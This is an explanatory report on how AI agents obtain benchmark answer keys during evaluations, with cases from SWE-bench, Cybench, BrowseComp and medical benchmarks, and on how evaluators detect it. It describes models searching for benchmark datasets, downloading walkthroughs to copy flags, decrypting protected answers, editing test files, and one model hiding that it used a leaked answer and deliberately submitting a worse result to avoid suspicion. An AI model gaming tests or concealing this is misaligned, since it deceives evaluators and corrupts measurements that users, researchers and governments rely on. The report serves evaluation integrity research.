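# Self-Initiated Test Gaming by AI Models: How Models Obtain Answer Keys and Test Data, and How Evaluators Detect It

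## How an AI evaluation works and where its answers are kept

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task, and a grader, usually a program, decides whether the result counts as a success. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, with a scoring rule, for measuring what a model can do. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use the scores to compare models and judge the capabilities of new ones.

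In 2025, several evaluators reported that language models had passed some tasks by looking up the answers, which nobody had asked them to do. The models searched the web for the solution, or read it in a file that the test's makers had left accessible, and then submitted it. How a model can do this depends on how the test runs and where its answers are kept.

The tests discussed here are mostly of agents, which are models that work in steps with tools such as a command line, a code interpreter or web search. An agent issues a command (a "tool call") and uses the result to choose the next one, sometimes for dozens of rounds. The harness is the software that runs the model on the tasks, gives it tools and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which sets and grades the tasks, from the agent harness, which passes the model's tool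 calls to the computer, but in practice "harness" refers to both. Tool calls run inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The transcript is the full record of the run: messages, reasoning where visible, tool calls and their results.

### One coding task from start to finish

The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, the site where these projects keep their code. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, and it made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. Each has a known solution, called the gold patch, which is the code change human developers originally made to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a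 subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness.

One of the 500, django-11099, concerns Django, a framework for building websites. It begins with a bug report by Grosse, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Grosse pointed out that Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` stands for the start of the text and `$` for the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end, so Django accepts a username with a line break after it. Grosse proposed using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only the true start and end.

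The harness prepares a sandbox with Django's code from before the fix and gives the agent the text of the report. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares this to what a project maintainer would see. The evaluator holds back the gold patch and the tests that came with it.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes how two agents fixed a pattern in Django that accepted usernames with a line break. System A looked for the file in a directory that did not exist, then found the right one and changed the pattern in both places where it occurs. It wrote two test scripts, which crashed because Django's settings were missing, and a third that tested only the patterns. Both patterns rejected a username with a line break, and the agent submitted its fix. The transcript of this two-line change is 98,806 characters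 long. System B first confirmed that the old pattern accepted the bad username, then made the same two edits and ran Django's 494 tests for its login system, all of which passed.

The scorer uses the hidden tests only after the agent has finished. It resets the code to its starting state, adds the test files from the original fix, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The patch must make the tests that failed before the developers' fix pass, without breaking those that already passed. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

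Both agents' patches differed slightly from the developers' patch. This gold patch, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, keeps `^` and changes only `$` to `\Z`. A developer explained under Grosse's report that `^` and `\A` behave alike in this setting. Both versions should pass because the scorer checks only what the code does, which also means that a pass doesn't show where a patch came from.

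An agent's own checks are a poor substitute for the hidden tests. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a twelve-turn run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on another Django task, django-11905, in which the agent read the right files and wrote a patch, but finished even though its attempts to run a test had failed for technical reasons. The patch then failed the official tests because it did not handle one kind of input, an omission that seeing those tests beforehand would have revealed.

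### A web question and a hacking exercise

Web-research benchmarks have a simpler form. BrowseComp, one of the most widely used, consists of questions about obscure facts scattered across the open web. The questions are hard to answer, but the answers are easy to check. The agent receives a question and a search tool, follows leads from page to page, and submits a short answer, which the grader compares with a reference answer. The evaluator cannot remove the search tool because the task depends on it, but the agent can also use it to reach a page that happens to contain the reference answers.

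In a capture-the-flag task, an exercise from hacking competitions, the agent receives a deliberately vulnerable program or a set of files to investigate. A secret string, called the flag, is hidden behind the weakness, and the grader checks only whether the agent submits that string. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such tasks from four competitions. The first human team to solve a task took from 2 minutes to 25 hours, depending on the task. The flag proves that the agent exploited the weakness as long as there is no other way to obtain it, since an agent that finds a copy of the flag can submit the same string without understanding the program.

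### Where the answers are

In this report, an answer key is any material that reveals the expected result: reference answers, flags, hidden tests or the gold patch. Copies can exist in at least seven places.

| Place | What a model could find there | Within reach without internet access? |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset host | The complete task record, reference answer included | No |
| Code repository | The later change that fixed the bug, with its tests | Yes, if the sandbox copy retains later history |
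| Later version of the software | Repaired code and updated tests | Only if somebody has installed it in the sandbox |
| Online write-ups | Walkthroughs, sometimes with the flag | No |
| Files in the sandbox | Leftover solutions, configuration values | Yes |
| The scorer's own program | Expected outputs, tests, a reference solution | Yes, if the agent can read the place where it runs |
| The model's training data | Answers the model can recall | Yes, and without any tool |

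The fix for the Django task is stored in several places. SWE-bench publishes its tasks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and each task's record has a field for the gold patch. The dataset guide describes this field with the words "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". The fix is also in Django's public code history. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately copied that history with every change, branch and version label, so that later changes to the original could not spoil the tasks. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark reproducible, but it means the copy contains the fix too.

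Anyone who installs a newer Django gets the repaired pattern. The source package that Debian, a Linux distribution, offers for version 4.2.27 also includes the tests. Its *test_validators.py* lists "trailingnewline" followed by a line break among the usernames that both validators must reject. Grosse's report is still online, with the discussion of the final fix underneath.

Grosse's own suggestion is different. It comes very close to the solution, but it is part of the bug report, and the evaluator meant the agent to have it. Some researchers call such hints "solution leaks" and think they make the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often propose a fix. They seem right that a hint does not spoil the test if a working developer would also have had it.

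Where answers can be found depends on the kind of task. Competitors often publish walkthroughs after a hacking contest ends, so many Cybench tasks, which come from such contests, have a write-up on the web. Solutions can also be left in the sandbox's files by mistake. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports a flag left in a configuration file. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST, the US government's standards institute, that evaluates AI models.) Answers are harder to remove from the scoring program, because it must contain the expected result in some form to check a submission.

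### When a model can meet them

A model can see the answers during training, months before anyone tests it. This is usually called training-data contamination. Brand and Denain think it safe to assume that current models have trained on the projects behind SWE-bench Verified. Django alone supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks, and half of all the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI later probed three models from different companies and found that each could reproduce the gold patch or the problem's wording for certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier django-11099, produced the new pattern from the fix and the exact line numbers of the change. Contamination seldom shows in a transcript, but GPT-5.2's visible reasoning on another Django task referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required and the problem text didn't mention.

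A model can also find answers early in a run, before it has seriously attempted the task. An agent usually begins by listing files, reading the project's history, or running a few searches. If a solution turns up at this stage, it can shape the rest of the agent's work, and the resulting patch may still look ordinary. The transcript helps in these cases because the harness records the command that brought up the answer. NIST calls this solution contamination and notes that it can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so that training cannot have been the source.

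The last opportunity for gaming comes during scoring. SWE-bench adds its hidden tests and restores the test files after the agent has stopped, so an agent gains nothing by editing those files beforehand. But the scorer must then run the agent's code in the same environment as the tests. Some security benchmarks score the agent while it works. On CVE-Bench, where the agent has to attack a server through a known flaw, the scoring system checks the server continuously during the attempt. Loopholes at this stage often allow grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task. An agent can do this without seeing any answers.

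### Why the problem grew with agents

When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the models it tested had no tools. The harness used a text search to pick out some relevant files, pasted them into the prompt, and took whatever patch the model wrote in reply. The best model in that set-up, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Without tools, a model could cheat only by recalling a newer version of the code from its training. To check for this, Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones, this time giving the models the right files. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models showed a similarly small gap, which the researchers took as a good sign. However, the models solved so few tasks from either period that the comparison was unlikely to detect a modest amount of recall.

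An agent can look up what it does not remember. Even the simplest SWE-bench harness, used for the benchmark's "Bash Only" ranking, gives the model a command line, which it can use to open any readable file in the sandbox or, if there is a connection, download a page. The complete code history that Jimenez and colleagues preserved therefore became a possible source of answers once models could run commands. Looking something up also gives the agent an exact copy, whereas recall is patchy and often slightly wrong. In OpenAI's probe, for example, GPT-5.2 recovered the decisive lines of one fix but put them in a slightly different place.

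Evaluators cannot simply remove an agent's tools, because tool use is part of what they want to measure. CAISI left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software packages a task required. The program that installs those packages can also install a newer version of Django, which may contain the fix the task asks for. NIST therefore treats loopholes as an especially serious problem in tests of agents.

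### What a score is supposed to show

Johnson and Helm write the benchmark score of a system f as y(f) = (1/M) Σ E[s(f(tⱼ))], where M is the number of tasks, f(tⱼ) is the system's run on task j, and s is 1 if the scorer accepts the run and 0 if it does not. E averages over random variation between runs. Evaluators use y as evidence of what a system can do. Brand and Denain, for example, argue that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects without help. This inference assumes that s is 1 because the agent worked out a repair, so it fails when the agent copies a patch, which also makes s equal to 1.

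Suppose that an agent attempts 500 tasks once each, the scorer accepts 400 of the runs, and the agent had copied the solution in 40 of those 400. The pass rate, the share of runs the scorer accepts, is 80%. The solve rate, the share accepted without cheating, is 72%. The model might have solved some of the 40 tasks unaided, but the copied runs don't show whether it could have, so the ability the evaluator wanted to measure could be anywhere from 72% to 80%.

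Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for CAISI, define cheating by its effect on the measurement. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. They treat whether the model broke an explicit rule, or should have known better, as a separate question. A developer with a new bug has no future version of the software to copy from, so a score that depends on copying does not predict how well the model will do that developer's work. Cheating also distorts comparisons, because a model that keeps to the purpose of the test can rank below one that does not.

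## Telling deliberate answer-seeking from accidental leakage

A copied answer earns the same mark whether the model memorised it during training, came across it by accident or went looking for it. An evaluator who finds one therefore has to decide whether the score still measures anything and whether the model did something it should not have. Two government institutes have published definitions of cheating that take opposite approaches to the problem.

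### How CAISI and AISI define cheating

CAISI defines cheating by its effect on the score. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides it into solution contamination and grader gaming. Training-data contamination is neither, because it happens before the test begins. In solution contamination, as NIST defines it, the model solves the task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real setting the test imitates.

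NIST writes that what matters for the validity of a measurement is "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's", so validity does not depend on what the model understood.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, bases its definition of cheating on what the model does. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats when it acts outside the task's scope or breaks its rules in order to reach its goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit. This definition suits AISI's hacking exercises, each of which has a defined scope and a set of rules. AISI does not mean to imply deceptive intent, but the words "in order to" imply a purpose, so a stray command that happened to go out of bounds would not seem to count as cheating.

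The two definitions differ on failed attempts. CAISI found that several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits had no effect. Its headline percentages exclude these runs because they cover only successful solutions that were due to cheating. AISI measures attempts, so it counts failed ones too. The definitions can also differ when there is no written rule. If an agent reads a fix that the test's makers forgot to remove, CAISI can call that cheating, but AISI first has to establish where the task's scope ended.

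### A scale of deliberate pursuit

Neither definition distinguishes a model that happened to see an answer from one that spent fifty steps searching for it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its audit method, HackDetect, uses a language model to examine the records of a finished run and judge separately what the test exposed, how the agent engaged with it, and whether the resulting score is misleading. Engagement can be "none", "passive", "active" or "engineered". "Engineered" means that the agent built a mechanism around the shortcut, such as a program that guesses the test's random seed.

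"Active" still covers a wide range of behaviour, from opening one suspicious file to tracking down a benchmark's dataset, so a finer scale is useful for cases involving answer keys.

| What the model does | Evidence for it | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a memorised answer | The answer, or a detail found only in the answer key, appears though no tool call supplied it | Solving the task unaided |
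| Meets a leaked answer by chance | The command had another purpose, and the answer was among the results | A search under a pretext |
| Looks for this task's solution | The model searches for the fix, walkthrough or flag, or opens later code to read the repair | Ordinary research or debugging |
| Looks for the benchmark itself | The model suspects a test, then searches for its name, dataset or reference answers | Searching for a distinctive phrase in the question |
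| Gets past a protection | The evaluator had put up a barrier, and the model took steps to defeat it | Walking through a barrier that was not working |

The order reflects how hard it is to find an innocent reason for each act. A developer with a real bug might well check whether somebody has already fixed it, but hardly anyone outside a test has a reason to look for the test's reference answers. Bypassing a barrier, as a model did when it decrypted BrowseComp's answers, is even harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because a barrier works much like a written prohibition.

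Answer access is self-initiated when a model gets the answer key by taking a step nobody asked for. The scale starts at a successful search for a solution. Recalling an answer doesn't count, nor does finding one by chance, even if what the model does afterwards is deliberate. The scale doesn't measure damage to the score, because a memorised answer can distort the score as much as a decrypted one.

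A run can shift from accidental leakage to deliberate answer-seeking within a few steps. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research agent whose search results included a discussion page titled "Answer of a question in browsecomp may be wrong". The agent remarked that this might be exactly the question it was trying to answer and opened the page, which contained a correction to the reference answer. The page may have appeared in the results by chance, but the agent chose to open it after stating its reason.

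*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes leaks of benchmark metadata, of the question's context and of the explicit answer. How much a leak reveals is not a reliable sign of intent, because a deliberate search for the answer may find only the benchmark's name and an innocent search can return the complete answer.

### What the model does with the answer

A model that has seen the answer can use or ignore it, and can disclose or hide having seen it. To establish whether the model used the answer, an evaluator compares the submission with the leaked material and with the work the model had done before seeing it. Disclosure must reach the evaluator, so a remark in the model's private reasoning does not count, because someone who receives only the final answer will not see it.

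It is hardest to prove that a model ignored an answer it had seen. Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 21 runs, including some in which an agent had read a held-out file but not used it in its submission. HackDetect correctly did not flag these as misleading, and it agreed with the human label on all 21 runs. But an agent could also use an answer just to confirm its own work, which would leave little trace in its submission. The checking instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) avoid this problem by letting an exposed answer count as a flaw even if the model ignores it. That makes sense for finding faulty tasks, but it doesn't show whether a particular score is wrong.

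Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report published with the model, describes an unusually clear case of a model choosing what to do with a leaked answer. An earlier version of the model had to estimate a number whose true value was in database records it had been told not to read. Later, while trying to fix a separate bug, it ran a search that matched more than it intended and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also reported more uncertainty than it had, reasoning that its range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

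Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's "features", which are patterns of internal activation that they associate with particular concepts. No worrying features were active while the model wrote the query, which suggested to them that the exposure was accidental. After the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and privileged information became strongly active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion when the model chose its range. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. The sequence of query, result, submission and stated reason is firmer evidence, and it also indicates that the model came across the answer by chance, then used it and hid that it had done so.

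The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, earlier versions of the model appeared to recognise an action as disallowed and then tried to conceal it. Anthropic had not observed this behaviour in the final version. Most of the tested interactions presumably contained no leaked answer, so the percentage gives little idea of how often a model fails to disclose one when it is present.

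According to *Overview*, an online summary of the same card, the model on another occasion used leaked answers to train predictive models that were unfairly accurate. It then submitted a less accurate one "so as to appear less suspicious". Hiding the cheating can lower a score, so an evaluator who looks only for suspiciously good results could miss it.

### When people are responsible

Developers can give a model test answers without the model doing anything. In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model. Its training data included reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, which were supposed to come only from the portions set aside for training. The developers should have left out GPQA, a science benchmark that has no such portion. Hugging Face hosts the entire test as a single set under the site's default label, "train". *A Sovereign, Open-Source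 Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that the developers' software selected data by that label, so reworded test questions went into the training data in both English and German.

People outside the project noticed this when they examined the published dataset, but the developers had not seen it in the scores. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 over the later phase of training, while its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose by 18.3 points. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that, in the initial results, the model also led an Nvidia model with the same architecture by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The consortium has since dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison.

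A complete transcript of the test would show Soofi S answering questions without searching for answers or opening a forbidden file, so it would be odd to say that it cheated. The decisive evidence was in the training data, which outsiders could inspect because the consortium had published it. When training data are secret, statistical tests for memorisation can help, but they cannot show whether the developers acted carelessly or on purpose.

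The people who build a harness can also leave answers in the agent's environment. One company did this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and said it was an accident. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* uses different terms depending on whether the model or the submitter is responsible. "Reward hacking" is when a model exploits a loophole, for example by finding the solution online, and the affected trial scores 0. "Cheating" is when a submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent task-specific information, and the whole submission is removed. The harsher penalty for cheating is reasonable, since a submitter who tampers with the set-up casts doubt on every trial in the entry. CAISI and AISI use "cheating" in almost the reverse sense.

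### Whether a model can cheat without breaking a rule

An agent told only to find the answer to a question may find it on a page that hosts the benchmark. It isn't obvious that the agent did anything wrong, since searching the web was the task and a user who only wanted the answer would be satisfied. Pang and colleagues grant that using such pages may be acceptable in everyday use. Coding agents have a similar defence. In one of CAISI's runs on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 downloaded the later code change that fixed the bug, explaining that it wanted this for "a lesson". Programmers normally study how others fixed a bug.

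Evaluators usually argue that the score is invalid whether the model sought the answer deliberately or came across it by accident. Shao and colleagues argue that searching, reading files and storing results for reuse can all comply with the rules and still ruin a measurement. In one of their examples, from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, an agent had to add a feature to the library catalogue OpenLibrary. It copied the project's public repository, searched the history for the change that added the feature, and took the finished files from there. The agent broke no explicit rule, but the run didn't show whether it could write the feature itself, which the test was meant to measure.

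This reply is correct, but it doesn't refute the objection. It is a reason to throw out the score but not to blame the model, since a run's score can be worthless even if the model did nothing forbidden.

The objection is weaker when the model's situation is clearer. It doesn't apply to the early version of Mythos Preview, which was explicitly told not to read the records and then concealed what it had seen. A model's own wording can also be evidence against it. In another run that Pang and colleagues examined, the agent opened a research paper and asked its reading tool to find "the ground truth answer" for the question, using the evaluators' term for the reference answer. This is good evidence that the agent suspected a test, but weaker evidence that it knew it was not supposed to look, because a model may recognise a benchmark without assuming that the rules of a school exam apply.

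Hamin and Edelman recommend setting clear rules in task prompts as well as closing loopholes. A copied answer is invalid with or without a rule against copying, but if the model copies despite the rule, the evaluator learns something about the model as well as the test.

### Evidence about the score and evidence about the model

Shao and colleagues require three kinds of evidence to show that a score is misleading: that the test exposed a shortcut, that the shortcut affected the result, and that the scorer gave credit for it. When they have a suitable comparison, they calculate the size of the distortion as G = S_exploit − S_intended, where S_exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, runs that closely matched the source paper's content averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs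 averaged 0.403, so G was 0.447. The two groups were not randomized, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

A score can be misleading even when the agent did not try to exploit anything. On WildClawBench, an agent that was supposed to summarise a book chapter read the chapter, stopped, and submitted nothing, and the scorer gave it full marks.

For training-data contamination, *LeakScale* (2026) similarly recommends both evidence that a model was exposed to the test questions and an estimate of how much this changed its score. Soofi S was certainly exposed, but its gradual 11.1-point rise on GPQA Diamond does not show how much the exposure changed its score, because some of the rise could be real improvement.

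Blaming a model requires evidence about what it knew and why it acted, but its own explanations and written reasoning are often poor sources. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Many said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for that action. In some runs, though, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. That is much stronger evidence, since it shows that the model had thought about the question.

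Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, in which the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) could influence how it was rewarded or penalised. A model trained this way might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Their absence would then prove little, though an open statement about avoiding suspicion would still be useful evidence.

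### Four cases on the scale

GPT-5 clearly sought out the answer to one Cybench task. NIST's transcript shows the model downloading online walkthroughs for the challenge, searching them for the characters that begin the flag, and, in its next turn, submitting the string it found. The score is invalid because the flag was meant to prove that the model had carried out the attack. Whether the model deserves blame depends on what its instructions said about using the web.

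Shao and colleagues examined a task from the AutoLab benchmark that required an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list in order. The task description mentioned a publicly documented optimal network with 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out the published design, showed no sign of searching for its own, and received full marks. Shao and colleagues class its engagement as active. On the scale used here, it looks more like recall, and a human expert might have done the same. The main fault is in the task, which was meant to test discovery but had a well-known answer.

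Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify. While fixing a bug in one SWE-bench Verified task, it searched the project's history for a string of numbers related to the tests and found a later change to the test logic for that bug. NIST found no run in which it had viewed the official solution. Searching a project's history is ordinary debugging, and the model may not have meant to find anything from after the bug report. Without a stated reason for the search, accidental leakage is the safer classification, although the model may have been looking for the solution.

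In the last case, from Pang and colleagues, a web-research agent wrote that its question probably came from a benchmark and searched for the exact wording. The search returned a dataset record with the answer, and the agent's final answer matched it. Searching for the benchmark itself is more plainly deliberate than anything Opus 4 did. However, the agent had found the same answer in independent sources earlier in the run. An evaluator could reasonably discard the run as a precaution, but would probably be wrong to record that the agent couldn't answer the question.

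## Looking up published answers with web search

Most web agents use two tools. One sends a query to a search engine and returns a list of page addresses, each with a short excerpt. The other opens a page and passes its content, or a summary, to the model. Given a test question, the agent searches for distinctive details from it, opens promising results, and repeats this until it has an answer.

A model researching a benchmark question can come across a copy of the benchmark, because a page containing the question matches a query built from its words unusually well. If the page also gives the reference answer, that answer enters the model's context, the text it works from at each step, and the model can repeat it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening with Sonar Deep Research, an agent made by the search company Perplexity. The agent had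 worked out its own answer to a question when it found a copy of the test on Hugging Face. It compared the two answers and submitted the one from the dataset.

### Finding a source or finding the answer key

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a transcript from AssistantBench, a benchmark of everyday web tasks. The agent had to find the closest eatery to a Connecticut state park that is still open at 11pm on Wednesdays. It was meant to compare maps and opening hours, but it found a dataset record that paired the exact question with "McDonald's". Because both methods use the web and can produce the same answer, Han and colleagues define search-time contamination by the source of the clue. A retrieved page contaminates the run if it gives away the answer because it derives from the test itself.

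This is harder to apply when the test's makers wrote their questions from pages that are online. PubMedQA consists of yes/no/maybe questions based on abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested an agent called Valyu, which can search PubMed, on 100 of these questions. The paper's appendix reports leaks on 65 of them, but its main text reports 78%. Many of these "leaks" are probably legitimate research, since a good medical researcher would also look for the right abstract, and PubMedQA's usual format gives the model that abstract to read.

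*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that looking things up on the live web is part of the ability being tested. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether a page the model used would exist if nobody had made the benchmark.

### The Scale AI study

In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face URL containing the benchmark's name. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4% of GPQA runs.

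The check is crude. For HLE, it looks for the letters "hle" anywhere in the address, so it would count a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" in its name and miss a copy of the exam under an unrelated name. A match also doesn't show that the page displayed an answer.

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, but those questions might just have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and retested the agents on the same contaminated questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, accuracy had been no higher on contaminated questions than on the others, yet blocking still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them. Retesting the same questions therefore revealed an effect that comparing different questions had missed.

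The 15% drop applies only to the contaminated questions. NIST later omitted this qualification when it cited the figure as the effect of blocking Hugging Face on the models' performance, which makes the problem sound much larger. If 3.4% of the questions are contaminated and blocking lowers accuracy on them by 15 points, the score on the whole benchmark falls by about half a point (0.034 × 15). Han and colleagues think even small distortions matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

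Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. When the researchers limited searches to pages older than the benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. This could be because later pages quote the questions, though later pages can also contain legitimate information. Date filters also miss some leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that Google's filter let through a page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the forecasting questions tested. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 55%. Perplexity uses a different filter, but it relies on pages being correctly dated, so some leaks may have survived the cutoff.

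The study shows agents coming across benchmark answers, but not searching for a benchmark by name. The agents had ordinary prompts, and the evidence is the pages they retrieved and what they did next. In some cases, the agent knowingly preferred the dataset's answer to its own. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

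### Medical exams on the open web

Copies of exam questions spread beyond dataset hosts to flashcard sites, homework services and revision forums. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026) used a more careful method to look for these copies. It ran six medical benchmarks, mainly on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose every step the researchers could inspect. They checked each page's address against a list of suspicious patterns and measured how much of the question's wording appeared on the page. A language model then judged whether the page contained both the exact question and its correct answer. On a sample that people had also labelled, the model found 83% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

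| Benchmark | Questions tested | Suspicious address in results | Answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 30% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 3% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 1% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which revision sites reproduce widely. The 24% figure covers only the longer half of the questions, because the researchers dropped the shorter half as likely to need only factual recall.

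The gap between the last two columns is a reason to be cautious about address matching. The search engine chooses which addresses to return, and the patterns include words as common as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test could match. This makes it hard to accept a suspicious address as a sign that the agent was looking for the benchmark instead of medical knowledge, as the study does.

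A retrieved answer, by contrast, had an obvious effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's tentative answer was correct 19% of the time at the step where a leak occurred and 79% of the time one step later. (The study counts a step without a tentative answer as wrong, which lowers the first figure.) After an answer leak, the agent was an estimated 2.27 times as likely as otherwise to reach a correct answer at any given step. After a merely suspicious address, it was an estimated 0.62 times as likely. Some websites listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which misled the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself.

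The study's headline estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, has much weaker support. It apparently comes from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without a suspicious address. These two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent retrieved answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by 2 points at most. The same subtraction on MedMCQA would imply that contamination lowered the score by 3 points.

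A rough calculation suggests a larger effect on MedMCQA, where web search raised the agent's accuracy from 72% to 87%. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right. If it would otherwise have gotten 72% of them right, leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points gained. The leaked questions may be easier or harder than average, so this estimate shows only the rough scale of the problem.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score much. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Because Google's system doesn't reveal its full search process, the 60 cases are evidence that it came across the answers, but not that it was looking for them.

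### Agents that look for the test

For Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues had a language model examine transcripts from several benchmarks. Their abstract describes agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent reached a reference answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

The published examples are milder than the abstract suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched for files on the dog genome, opened a Hugging Face result, recognised a benchmark task and went back to looking for the genome files. In the Connecticut case, it noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, then planned a search to check whether McDonald's really was the closest place open. GPT-4.1 came across an answer in a paper summary, didn't use it, and submitted a blank answer. All three cases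 began with an ordinary query, so they are encounters rather than deliberate searches for test answers.

Pang and colleagues have better evidence of deliberate searching. One agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark called DeepHalluBench and reasoned that the benchmark might include "ground truth answers". It searched for the raw data file, found it, and read the answer there. Another agent came across a copy of the test by chance, in a Hugging Face record among its search results, and opened it because it "might contain the answer directly".

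Their audit covered five open agents on BrowseComp. They counted a run if it tried to reach benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the returned content closely matched the question. The count includes deliberate searches and chance finds that the agent chose to open. Such runs made up 2.1% to 11.2% of each agent's total. For the agent with the highest share, Agents-A1, blocking the material cut accuracy on the affected questions from 91.6% to 46.5% and lowered its overall score by 5.1 points. Apodex-mini had a share of 3.3%, but blocking the material lowered its overall score by only 0.1 points because it could still answer most of the affected questions.

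Reading a leaked answer doesn't guarantee a pass, either. The agent that opened a discussion page with a correction to one of BrowseComp's reference answers repeated that correction in its reasoning, but the grader marked its final answer wrong.

### What blocklists miss

A blocklist is a set of addresses or words that the harness blocks. In Pang and colleagues' harness, the page-opening tool rejects known dataset hosts and any address containing a benchmark's name, and the search tool removes those hosts and names from queries and results. This closes the obvious route to the answers with little effort, and the evaluator can rerun affected questions to see which ones the agent can answer without the leak.

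After publishing a BrowseComp score of 86.81% for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents, Anthropic improved its detection and found 11 answers that the agents had obtained in unintended ways. It extended the blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the score fell to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score more than three times as much, so a rerun is fairer to the model, provided the new blocklist closes every route to the answers.

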